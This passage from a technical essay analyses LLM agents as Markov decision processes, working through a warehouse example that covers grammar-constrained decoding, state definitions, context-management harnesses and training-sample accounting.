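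The limit $D_{\max}$ is ambiguous too. By definition it applies to calls nested inside other calls, but Adams and colleagues justify it by pointing to systems that stop after a fixed number of calls, typically three for search and two for coding. The two readings give different counts for the warehouse run, which has two calls but a nesting depth of one.

### Constrained decoding

Many MDPs allow different actions in different states: a chess player cannot move a captured piece. Constrained decoding gives a language model a state-dependent action set of this kind. A formal grammar defines the valid outputs, and after each token a parser determines which tokens could still lead to one. The software sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of zero. If $A(s)$ is the set of allowed tokens in state $s$ and $p$ is the model's original distribution,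 the new distribution is

$$q(t \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid s)} & \text{if } t \in A(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After `reserve(`, for example, the grammar might allow only digits, and after `reserve(7` only another digit or a comma. The software also has to match the model's tokens to the grammar's symbols. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, a token may cover several symbols, such as a number and a comma, or only part of one.

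An agent's grammar has to change in the middle of a reply. Almost any text is valid until a call opens, then only the names of available tools are valid, and then only arguments of the right type for the chosen tool. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes an engine built for such switches. The mask, like whether a call is open, needs no extra variable in the state, as long as the context also determines which tools are available. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, a grammar that fixes every tool's parameter names and types has 1,106 parser states, far fewer than the number of possible contexts.

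*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts prompting and fine-tuning, which can make a malformed call unlikely, with masking, which makes it impossible. Masking guarantees only the call's form, so `reserve(2, 7)`, which reserves seven units of item 2, is valid even if it is the wrong call. A run that reaches its token limit mid-call also still ends with an incomplete call.

### How a mask changes the choice between calls

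A mask depends on whether a token can lead to a valid call, not on how likely the model is to complete one, so masking can change the probabilities of whole calls. Suppose the warehouse agent has received the result `8` and the grammar now allows only two outputs, `stock(7)` and `reserve(7, 2)`. Without the mask, the model starts with `stock(` 60% of the time and `reserve(` 40%. After `stock(`, it completes the valid call only 20% of the time, because it tends to put the item number in quotation marks, which the grammar forbids. After `reserve(`, it completes the valid call 90% of the time.

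| | `stock(7)` | `reserve(7, 2)` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Share of all valid calls | 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25 | 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |

With the mask, the first token determines the whole call, because only one continuation is possible after it. The needless stock check becomes the more likely call. If runs succeed 95% of the time after the reservation and 20% after the stock check, the agent succeeds 50% of the time with the mask, compared with 76% if its calls followed the shares in the middle row.

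*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Its grammar accepts 17 strings: 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. A model that picks each digit at random would produce all 17 equally often without a mask, but with one it produces 00000 half the time.

Özgü and colleagues regard the shares among valid outputs as the correct target, which is debatable for tool calls. A stock check with the item number in quotation marks is a badly formatted version of the same request, so the model's true split between the tools was 60 to 40, and the mask preserves it. Their target is easier to defend when the forbidden continuations mean something different, such as a check on an item missing from the grammar's list, because the mask would then turn a request for one thing into a request for another.

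*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that the software would have to weight each candidate token by the model's probability of completing a valid output after it to match the target exactly. In the example the weights are 0.2 and 0.9, which turn 60–40 into 25–75. A realistic grammar allows too many completions to calculate these weights by adding up their probabilities, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate them from the parser's state and the candidate token. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking alone, measured by KL divergence, and took at most 25% more time. They did not test this method on tool calls.

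A developer who trains the agent can avoid the problem by keeping the mask on during training. *GrammarRL* (2026) treats the masked distribution as the policy and adjusts it using rewards for whole outputs, so what the model would have generated without the mask no longer matters. In the warehouse, such training would shift probability from `stock(` to `reserve(` because the reservations succeed more often.

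### Options the grammar leaves out

Sometimes the right decision is to call no tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested how a mask affects this decision in three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model received 200 requests that one of ten tools could handle and 200 that none could, in both English and Korean. The mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None". Compared with free generation, masking made the models choose the right tool more often in all six combinations of model and language. But they correctly answered "None" less often in four of the six, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not clearly improve in the other two.

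Some of this loss came from requiring the masked models to answer on one line, an effect Lee measured separately. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit lowered the share of correct "None" answers by 20.0 points, and the mask then raised it by 19.5. Much of this gain came from making answers readable, since 545 of the 698 such answers that the mask changed from wrong to right had been unreadable before.

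A grammar can also rule out tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes this risk for agents that must produce structured output in JSON. If the grammar for that output is active from the first token, the model cannot generate the markers that open a tool call. A warehouse agent under such a mask could report a reservation but could not call the tool that makes one. Training under the same mask would not help, because a call with zero probability never appears in a rollout and so is never rewarded.

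## The state: context, memory and what lies outside both

The state of the same warehouse agent can be defined in several ways. One definition includes the database, another adds a memory, and the token-by-token run lists only the context. The choice determines whether the model is an MDP and whether it shows why an action is good or only how good it is.

### Why a complete history is always a Markov state

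Let $h_t$ be the complete history of a run: the prompt, every generated token and every tool result, in order. After the token $a_t$ and any result $o$, the next history is $h_{t+1} = h_t \cdot a_t \cdot o$. Every earlier history is a prefix of $h_t$, so anyone who has $h_t$ learns nothing new from the earlier ones:

$$P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots) = P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

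A state that contains the full history satisfies the Markov property without any assumption about the environment. For example, if the warehouse software rejected every third call, the history would still determine when the next rejection is due, because it contains all the calls.

We learn little about a particular environment from a property that holds for all of them. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, describes the whole history as a state that is "always sufficient but not very useful". An MDP is normally useful because its states recur. A robot in a maze passes the same junction many times, and each visit improves the estimate of where a left turn leads. A history cannot recur within a run, because it gets longer at every step. It recurs in another run only if every token and every result match.

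Rollouts often have identical histories near the start, since all rollouts of a task begin with the same prompt, and identical histories are plausible over a run of 19 tokens. But if each token has a probability of 0.98, a particular sequence of 2,000 tokens has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-18}$. Most histories in a long run therefore occur only once. Experience with one history helps with another only because a neural network responds similarly to similar text, and the MDP does not provide this generalization.

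Hutter illustrates the cost of remembering too much with a series of fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so the last two flips determine it completely. He scores each definition of the state by the number of bits needed to encode the states and rewards, including the cost of learning their probabilities. For 1,000 flips, his formulas give:

| Flips kept in the state | Possible states | Bits |
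|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,279 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,701 |

A state with five flips contains everything that a state with two does, but the learner scores far worse with five because it has to spread the same data over eight times as many states.

### Complete, trimmed and hidden

A context can relate to the history and the world in three ways.

| Situation | In the warehouse | Is the context alone a Markov state? |
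|---|---|---|
| Complete context | The prompt gives the opening stock, every call and result is still there, and nobody else places orders | Yes |
| Trimmed context | The harness has removed an earlier call and its result | Not in general |
| Hidden world | Every call and result is still there, but other customers also place orders | Yes, and the hidden facts appear as chance |

In a hidden world, let $w$ be the facts the agent cannot read, such as the current stock. The belief $b(w \mid h)$ is the probability of those facts given the history. The probability of the next result is then an average over everything the hidden facts might be:

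$$P(o \mid h, a) = \sum_w b(w \mid h)\, P(o \mid w, a)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the history and the action, so the histories still form an MDP. As *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains, the belief summarises the history without losing anything relevant to the best decision. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, add that the belief does not depend on the agent's strategy. Once the calls and results are given, the agent's reasons for making those calls do not affect the belief. The transition probabilities therefore stay the same while training changes the policy, as an MDP requires.

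Trimming breaks this. Suppose the harness keeps only the prompt and the latest call with its result, and the context now ends with `stock(7)` and the result `6`. Two histories could have led here:

- The agent reserved two of eight units and then checked the stock. The task is complete.
- The agent has only checked the stock, and there were six units from the start. It still has to reserve two.

The contexts are identical, but a final answer now earns 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. The average reward for answering depends on how often each history occurs, which depends on the policy. If 30% of the runs that reach this context have already made the reservation, answering earns an average of 0.3. If training reduces that share to 5%, the same action in the same context earns an average of 0.05, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. A fixed reward function $R(s, a)$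 cannot give both averages.

Sinha and Mahajan state two conditions under which a shortened history works as a state. It must give the same expected reward for each action as the full history, and it must predict its own next value as well as the full history does. They give a fixed window of recent observations as a simple example that can fail these conditions. When the conditions don't hold, an optimal policy that depends only on the current state is no longer guaranteed to exist, and an agent may do better by randomising its actions or by following different rules at different times.

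Removing text is often harmless, and a summary that recorded the reservation would have avoided the problem above. The two conditions are also stricter than necessary. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) proves that a shortened history can be enough for optimal decisions even if it is not Markov, as long as the optimal values depend only on what remains. If nobody else places orders, an agent cannot predict from the summary "at least five free" whether the next stock check will return 8 or 9, but the same reservation is best in either case and earns the same reward.

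The pair of context and memory in *AGILE* is a valid state if whatever the agent clears without storing has no bearing on later events. This condition fails when a returning customer refers to a deleted conversation. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) uses separate symbols for the full history, $h^t$, and the agent's internal representation of it, $m^t = f(h^t)$, where $f$ may truncate, summarise or retrieve, as real harnesses do.

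### What an agent cannot read

The hidden part of the world can be far larger than the context. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's digital workspace, whose state may include millions of files along with service settings and system logs. Web agents face the same problem on a smaller scale. In the WebArena benchmark, agents receive only the active browser tab or part of a page and have to infer the rest of the site from what they have already seen (*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, 2026).

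Other hidden facts concern people and software. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with customer records, a simulated user has private instructions that the agent never receives, and the checks that determine success are also hidden. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes the user's intent, the actual code of every tool and the condition of every service in the hidden state. An overloaded server then causes a timeout, whereas in a model built on histories the timeout is just one possible result of the call.

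These papers all use POMDPs. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an MDP for similar tasks and defines the state as whatever part of the environment the agent can access, such as page contents and tool outputs. That is valid if the state includes everything the agent has accessed so far. If the state is only the current page, it is an observation, and the right action on a given page can depend on what happened earlier.

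Hidden facts can depend on the policy if several rollouts share one live environment. Suppose four rollouts of the warehouse task use the same database, which starts with eight free units. The first two reserve two units each, leaving four. The third should reserve nothing, so its task is different, which makes the group's average reward a poor baseline. The usual fix is to give each rollout its own copy of the environment, but a company may not be able to copy its systems.

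For such cases, Li, Inan and colleagues built a simulator that predicts the result of an action without carrying it out. It can look things up in the real environment but cannot change anything there. They compared it with a simulator that works from a single fixed prompt, using each to choose between possible runs of an agent. The agent's success rate, averaged across all their tests, was 40 percentage points higher with the simulator that could look things up.

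They explain that nobody can tell in advance which hidden facts will matter. A customer's record may point to an account, the account to a policy and the policy to an exception. If each of three lookups leads to one of ten possible items, a simulator that reads as it goes needs at most four reads. According to their bound, one that must choose all its reads beforehand needs about 900 to keep its error rate at 10%. This is a worst case, but it shows why writing the world's state into the context is rarely a practical way to remove partial observability.

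### What a second stock check is worth

Suppose the warehouse agent's last check showed five units of item 7, exactly the minimum. With probability 0.1, another customer has since taken one. The reward is 1 for a right decision, −4 for a wrong reservation and 0 for a wrong refusal, and a new stock check subtracts 0.05. Nobody places an order between the new check and the decision.

| Choice | If five are free (0.9) | If four are free (0.1) | Expected reward |
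|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve at once | 1 | −4 | 0.50 |
| Refuse at once | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Check, then decide | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The check is worth 0.45 more than an immediate reservation because it lets the agent reserve in one case and refuse in the other.

A POMDP represents this directly. It has two hidden states, five units free and four units free, and the agent's belief is the probability $b$ that someone has taken a unit and only four are free. Reserving at once is worth $1 - 5b$, refusing is worth $b$, and checking again is worth 0.95 whatever $b$ is. Checking again is therefore best whenever $b$ is between 0.01 and 0.95.

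An MDP whose state is the context gives the same values, 0.50 and 0.95, and the same best action. But its transition table lists the 0.1 probability that a reservation goes wrong separately from the 0.1 probability that a stock check returns `4`, and doesn't show that both outcomes come from the same missing unit.

A second warehouse shows why that matters. Its stock never changes, but its software misfiles one reservation in ten, with the same penalty of 4. An immediate reservation is again worth 0.50, so the table's entry for it is unchanged. A check always returns `5` and prevents nothing, so checking first is worth only 0.45. The two tables differ only in their entries for the check and for the longer contexts that follow it. The POMDP makes the difference explicit, because the risk in the first warehouse comes from a hidden fact that a tool can reveal, while the risk in the second comes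 from the reservation itself.

Policy-gradient training does not need this explanation, because if enough rollouts include a second check, their higher rewards will make the check more likely. The explanation is more useful to whoever designs or repairs the agent. If a new sales channel doubles the chance of a missing unit to 0.2, the designer changes one number in the POMDP, and the value of an immediate reservation falls to 0. In the context-only model, the designer has to find and change every entry that depends on that chance.

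### Histories against explicit states

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, tested whether using the history as the state also makes learning harder. Their simplest task is a combination lock with ten positions in a row and two actions at each. The correct action moves the agent one position forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal.

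They trained two small neural networks on it. One received the current position and solved the lock within 30,000 steps. The other received the list of all previous actions and had not solved it after 800,000. The list determines the position, but an agent can work the position out only if it already knows the combination. Until then, each of the 512 possible sequences of nine actions is a separate input, while the first network has only ten inputs to learn.

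They then trained language models on three puzzles: Sudoku; Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; and Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs between cells. One version of each model received the starting board and a list of the moves made since, while the other received only the current board. Both versions trained briefly by imitation and then with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, replacing the starting board and move list with the current board raised the success rate from 92.3% to 97.1% on Sudoku, from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki.

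A fuller set of results, with slightly different scores for the history version, adds a model that received every board and every move so far:

| Input to Qwen3-4B | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| First board and all moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All boards and all moves | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Most of the gain on the two harder puzzles thus came from giving the model the current board, and a smaller part from removing the history. Removing the history also helped less consistently. On Sokoban puzzles that needed more moves than those in training, the model given all boards scored 30.2% and the model given only the current board scored 31.6%.

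The history version failed partly because of reinforcement learning. When trained only on a larger set of examples of good play, it solved 57.9% of the Futoshiki puzzles, against 62.5% for the version with the current board. In another experiment, Yuan and Xie replaced GRPO's estimated advantages with exact ones for each move, and the history version solved 54.8%. So a model can learn to play from a list of moves, but a single reward at the end of the puzzle was too little for it to learn from.

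During training, the puzzle software supplied the current board. For the tests, Yuan and Xie replaced the software with a second language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they had trained on 91,000 to 174,000 examples per puzzle to predict the next board from the current board and the move. Prediction errors accumulate, so the performance guarantee includes a penalty of $2H^3\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of moves and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per prediction. With ten moves and an error rate of 0.1%, the penalty is 2 out of a maximum return of 10. The benefit is that the rest of the guarantee depends on how well training covers the states rather than all possible sequences of moves.

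The results have limited implications for agents because a puzzle board is small, fully visible and changes only when the player moves, and the theory assumes an environment without chance. Other customers also change the warehouse's stock, so no model could predict it in this way, and the agent has to query the database.

The history version also had less information than most agents. It received its own moves but not their results, as if the warehouse context contained `stock(7)` and `reserve(7, 2)` but neither the `8` nor the confirmation. An ordinary agent's context is closer to the middle row of the table. Yuan and Xie also made the models output each move without reasoning first, because the model otherwise tended to work out future boards in its reasoning, which is a way of reconstructing the state from the history.

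The finding should transfer best to tasks with a compact state that software can compute exactly. The paper suggests debugging, where an agent could work from the current code and the latest test output instead of a list of its edits. It also warns that a summary is such a state only if any two histories with the same summary lead to the same future. Methods that merely shorten the context do not ensure this.

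### Is there a state space at all?

Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, make the more radical objection that no state space exists in advance. Websites, terminals and similar environments produce text rather than states, so someone has to decide which differences between histories count, and that depends on the goal. The contents of a shopping basket matter to an agent that is about to pay but not to one that is summarising the shop's website. A state detailed enough for every possible goal would be close to the full history, while any simpler state would suit only some goals. Without a state space, they argue, the transition function, value functions and policy gradients are all undefined.

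The first half of this argument is sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because the set of histories is itself a state space fixed in advance. Hutter's 2014 paper defines optimal values directly on histories, without assuming that the environment is Markov:

$$Q^*(h, a) = \sum_{o, r} P(o, r \mid h, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^*(h')\,\big]$$

Here $h'$ is the history $h$ extended by the action $a$, the observation $o$ and the reward $r$. Every term is well defined. The equation also allows for varying goals, since an agent's instruction is part of its context and therefore part of the history. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that agents that act on raw histories work well in practice. Hutter's equation is a counterexample to their claim that this approach gives no object on which to define transitions or values.

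Their objection does hold against the idea that an environment comes with a *compact* state. Hutter points out that the history on the right of his equation is always longer than the one on the left, so a learner cannot estimate the values by counting visits. Using the full history as the state makes the mathematics valid but doesn't make the problem smaller. Someone still has to find a useful summary of that history, and the formalism doesn't provide a way to do so.

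Jeong and colleagues have the agent build a state as it works. The agent first writes a plan made of conditions that should become true. For the warehouse, these might be "the current stock of item 7 is known", "two units are reserved if at least five were free" and "the customer has an answer". The agent then chooses an action to satisfy the next condition, and a validator, usually a prompted language model, checks the result. A satisfied condition becomes the new state. One action may satisfy several conditions, and repeated failures lead to a new plan.

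The paper proves that the next such state depends only on the current one and the rest of the plan. The proof assumes that the environment's response depends on the past only through those two things, which is most of what needs proving. The assumption can easily fail. "The current stock of item 7 is known" is true whether the result was 8 or 1, but a reservation of two units succeeds in the first case and fails in the second.

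When used to run an agent, the method scored 59.2 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, compared with 47.9 for the next-best method that needed no training. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, it gave exactly the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 34.2% for the best alternative, which used an older model. Failed runs were also easier to diagnose, since each showed which condition the agent could not satisfy.

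These results support checking intermediate steps. They do not show that MDP analysis was impossible before, and the authors say they have not yet applied it to the runs. Their validated states can also be wrong. On MuSiQue, the validator's verdict that the agent had reached its goal matched the correct answer only 60% of the time. Even a correct verdict can become outdated. If the validator confirms that at least five units are free and another customer then takes one, the recorded state still contains the old condition, whereas a POMDP would lower that condition's probability from 1 to 0.9.

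## The transition: what the software does between two model calls

In the warehouse run, the harness appends each tool result to the context and leaves the rest of it unchanged, but an MDP does not require this. *Step-level MDP*, a page of the Agent-R1 software's documentation, treats appending as one of many possible transitions and allows the software to summarise, shorten or replace the context between two model calls. Real harnesses do all three, and also start other agents, run several calls at once and wait for slow tools while the world changes.

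### How harnesses build the next prompt

Suppose the warehouse agent writes a passage of reasoning before each call, $r_1$ before the stock check and $r_2$ before the reservation. After the reservation, the harness has to build the prompt for the final answer. $C_0$ is again the starting context.

| Rule | Next prompt |
|---|---|
| Append everything | $C_0$ $r_1$ `stock(7)` `8` $r_2$ `reserve(7, 2)` `reserved 2` |
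| Remove earlier reasoning | $C_0$ `stock(7)` `8` `reserve(7, 2)` `reserved 2` |
| Keep only the latest call | $C_0$ `reserve(7, 2)` `reserved 2` |
| Summarise | $C_0$ "Eight units were free. The agent has reserved two." |

An agent that appends everything to its context eventually fills the window. As *MEMENTO* (2026) points out, a larger window only postpones the problem, and models often underuse information in long inputs.

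Shortening the context can also make an agent more accurate. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that fills in expense reports. With its full history in context, the agent completed the itemisation in 71.0% of cases. Keeping only the last five tool calls raised this to 79.0%, and adding a short summary of earlier progress raised it to 91.6%, using 3.4% more tokens. Old snapshots of the form left in the context misled the agent, but without a record of its earlier steps it tended to stop too soon.

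The simplest rule for fitting the history into the prompt, which *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses as its baseline, keeps the longest run of recent entries that fits. If three attempts took 40, 30 and 50 tokens and there is room for 100, the harness drops the first attempt for good. "Folding" instead keeps a short digest of every attempt and lets the agent reopen some of them in full. *ReFold* (2026) keeps the whole history in the harness and compresses only the copy that goes into the prompt. It also reports that compressing tool outputs alone is often not enough, because the instructions and the agent's own commands and reasoning took up about two thirds of the budget.

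The best transition function depends on the policy it is paired with. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a separate context manager for each of four search agents. On average, the managers left about 7,000 tokens in context for the agent built on GLM, but only 1,900 for the weaker agent built on DeepSeek.

### The environment begins where generation ends

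*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company MiniMax, builds this freedom into its definition. The policy is the language model, and the environment is everything outside its generation process, including the harness. An action is one complete response, which may contain reasoning, a tool call, a request to change the context or a message to another agent. The state $s_t$ is the content of the context window, and the next state is

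$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{trans}}(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation that comes back and $f_{\text{trans}}$ can be any function. Appending is the special case in which $f_{\text{trans}}$ joins its three arguments end to end.

Each pair of prompt and response is one training sample. The warehouse run gives three: $C_0$ with `stock(7)`, the next prompt with `reserve(7, 2)`, and the last prompt with the final answer. The trainer computes the probability of each response given the exact prompt that produced it. This calculation is the same whether the harness appended, cut or rewrote text between calls, because the harness's rules do not depend on the model's parameters. The trainer still assigns credit across the whole run, so the stock check can earn part of the reward for a correct reservation.

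A token-level model can let the context shrink as well as grow, because treating each token as an action does not determine what the executor does after it. The executor in *AGILE*, for example, acts after every token and can clear the context. Agent-R1's documentation attributes contexts that can only grow to the token-level view, but that criticism applies only to frameworks that define the transition as appending.

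### Keeping earlier reasoning

MiniMax keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, which corresponds to the first row of the table above. Many applications remove it, often by accident. According to MiniMax (2025), a widely used OpenAI interface had no way to send reasoning back with the next request, so the harness dropped it even if nobody had chosen that rule. The company compared the two rules on the first M2 model:

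| Benchmark | Main task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² | Customer service | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Web search | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 |

Keeping the reasoning helped on all five. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports the same pattern and lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large gains, but software repair has the smallest gain in these figures.

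The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the information in the reasoning. MiniMax trained M2 on examples that kept earlier reasoning, so removing it also gives the model prompts unlike those it was trained on. A model trained without earlier reasoning might lose less.

MiniMax does not always keep everything either. In its web-search tests of the later M2.7, the harness deletes all of the model's replies and tool results once they fill more than 30% of the maximum context, which is about 58,000 tokens for a 192,000-token window.

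### Context rules the trainer can and cannot see

MiniMax distinguishes white-box agents, whose context rules are part of the training software, from black-box agents, whose rules are not. For a white-box agent, the trainer applies the rules itself and can reconstruct the exact prompt at every step. A black-box agent sends its requests to a gateway, which passes them to the model and records each prompt and response. These records contain what the model received but not the rules the harness used to choose it.

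Both methods train the model on the prompts it will receive in use. MiniMax explains in *Forge*, a description of its training system, that earlier models performed worse when developers added context management only after training, because the models then received sudden cuts and summaries they had never encountered. With a white-box agent, developers can also change the context rule and train the model on the result.

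The black-box method works even when the harness is a closed program. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model through four coding harnesses without changing their code. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.6 points with Codex, 6.2 with Pi, 4.8 with Claude Code and 0.6 with Qwen Code. The model and the benchmark were the same each time, so the gain depended heavily on the harness.

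### The harness as hidden state

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a training framework from Microsoft, use a POMDP for the same kind of software. Their hidden state has two parts:

$$s_t = (s_t^{\text{harness}}, s_t^{\text{env}})$$

The harness uses its own state to select messages, and a template and a tokenizer turn these into the prompt $p_t$. The model draws its response from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t)$ and never has direct access to $s_t$.

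This definition is more accurate than MiniMax's, which lets the transition change the agent loop's internal state but includes only the context window in $s_t$. If the warehouse harness keeps only the latest call in the prompt and stops every run after ten calls, the context does not show whether another stock check would use up the last call. The context alone is then not a Markov state, even if nobody else uses the warehouse.

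The developer controls the harness, so this hidden information is easy to reveal, unlike other customers' orders. *Memex(RL)* (2026) adds a line to each observation giving the current context size and the threshold for compressing it. The agent can then learn to summarise at a convenient point, or to carry on if it has almost finished.

### When the model writes the summary

The language model itself often writes the summary that replaces its history. *FoldAct* (2025) describes this as violating a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, because the policy changes its own future observations. Whether this violates the assumption depends on how the trainer classifies the summary.

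Suppose the warehouse agent's summaries mention a completed reservation 70% of the time early in training and 95% later. If the trainer treats the summary as part of the transition, the probabilities of the next states change for the same call in the same context, although nobody has changed the harness or the warehouse. The transition function then depends on the model's parameters, which an MDP does not allow. If the trainer treats the summary's tokens as actions instead, the improvement is a change in the policy, and the transition follows a fixed rule that replaces the history with whatever the model has just written.

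*CompactionRL* (2026) takes the second approach. When the remaining space falls below a threshold, the harness appends an instruction to summarise, the policy writes the summary, and training adjusts the probabilities of its tokens along with all the others. In *ReSum* (2025), summaries divide the rollout into segments, which all share the reward for the final answer. So a summary that leaves out the reservation gets a low reward if it leads the agent to reserve twice.

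*FoldAct* also addresses the problem that a model may choose differently after reading a summary than it would with the full history. The method stores the full history and penalises differences between the model's token probabilities given the summary and given the full history. This helps only if the full history leads to better choices, which it did not for the expense-report agent.

In most of these systems, the harness decides when to summarise. *ACM* (2026) instead makes context management an action the agent can take at any point, and contrasts this with harnesses that force a summary when the context is, for example, 90% full. The token-level model can represent both. A forced summary begins with text the harness inserts, while a voluntary one begins with a token the model generates.

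### One rollout, several training samples

When the harness only appends, each prompt begins with the previous prompt and response, and the trainer can join all the calls into one long sample. He et al. join two calls only if this match holds token for token. The match fails when the harness replaces earlier text with a summary or starts a subagent, a second agent with its own context. It can also fail when the text is tokenized again and gives a different sequence.

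Breaks are common. When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, only 36% of rollouts on average remained a single sample, and the average rollout produced 2.4 samples. According to Xu and colleagues, one coding problem can produce hundreds of samples if none are joined.

The number of samples a rollout breaks into can change what the model learns. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so the result depends on what the trainer averages over. In He and colleagues' example, a successful rollout breaks into three samples, each of which inherits its reward of 1, while a failed rollout stays whole.

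| | Counting by rollout | Counting by sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Baseline | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Reward minus baseline, success | +1/2 | +1/4 |
| Reward minus baseline, failure | −1/2 | −3/4 |

Counting by sample makes a policy that succeeded once in two attempts look as if it succeeded three times in four. Because a summary or a change in token boundaries should not alter the baseline for the whole group, He and colleagues prefer to count by rollout. Counting by rollout is the right choice if the baseline is meant to estimate the policy's average return on the task.

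However, changing the baseline alone did not help. In their coding experiment, the agent's best validation score was 35.0% when they counted by sample and 33.1% when they counted by rollout. It reached 38.2% when they also gave every rollout the same total weight in the update.

The example suggests a reason. Suppose all four samples are the same length and every token has equal weight. Counted by sample, the three positive samples add up to +3/4, which balances the failure's −3/4. Counted by rollout, they add up to +3/2 against the failure's −1/2, so the successful rollout outweighs the failed one. Giving each rollout equal weight restores the balance, at +1/2 and −1/2. The scores fit this explanation, but with only about 400 test tasks, differences of a few points could partly be chance.

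### Subagents and parallel calls

Suppose the warehouse agent has a subagent check whether item 7 has at least five free units. The subagent calls `stock(7)`, receives `8` and returns "yes". Only that answer enters the warehouse agent's context. In the warehouse agent's decision process, the subagent's entire run is part of one transition.

Training the language model does not change the probability of a given result from an ordinary tool. But if the subagent uses the same model, each training update can change its answers. The trainer can handle this as it does summaries, by treating the subagent's tokens as actions and training on them as separate samples.

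*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendars and shopping. In one set of tasks, the main agent could use the apps only by sending requests to a subagent for each one. The agents completed 8.5% of these tasks with the 2025 model Llama 4 Maverick in both roles, 29.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet in both roles, and 16% and 18% with the two mixed pairings. The subagent's ability affects the outcome of a request even when the main agent's policy stays the same.

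In the warehouse, the executor runs each call at its closing bracket and appends the result at once, so the model cannot write a second call before it has the first result. Parallel calls need a small change to this rule so that the executor holds calls until the end of the turn and then runs them together. This works well for `stock(7)` and `stock(9)`, which do not affect each other.

Running calls in parallel works badly for `stock(7)` and `reserve(7, 2)`. The stock check might return 8 or 6, depending on which call reaches the database first, and the reservation goes through before the agent knows whether five units were free. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) handles a related risk by starting calls early but holding back sensitive ones until the agent confirms them. When Froger and colleagues let their agents make parallel calls, the agents used less time and fewer tokens but did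 not complete more tasks.

### Results that arrive late

Some harnesses let the model continue while a tool is still running. The state must then include the unfinished calls, and a result can arrive many tokens after the call that requested it. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) notes that the result typically still enters the context as a later event in a single sequence. The token-level model can represent this, but the effect of the bracket that closes a tool call may appear in the transition of a later, unrelated token.

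Agents can handle such delays badly. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models two or three tasks at once and delayed the tool results. A good agent would start one task and work on another while it waited. Weaker models often made the next call in the same task straight away, sometimes with invented values for the missing result. In the warehouse, a model doing this would reserve two units, assuming that the stock check will return at least five. The best of the 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed all its tasks correctly in 38% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

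Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, go further by running several streams of text from one model at the same time. One stream might reason about a problem while another reports progress to the user, and each can use the other's text as it appears. The model stores the results of processing earlier tokens in an internal memory. When two streams read each other while both are growing, that memory matches no single sequence of tokens. The context alone is then not enough to define the state, because the order and timing of the two streams also matter.

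### Steps that take time

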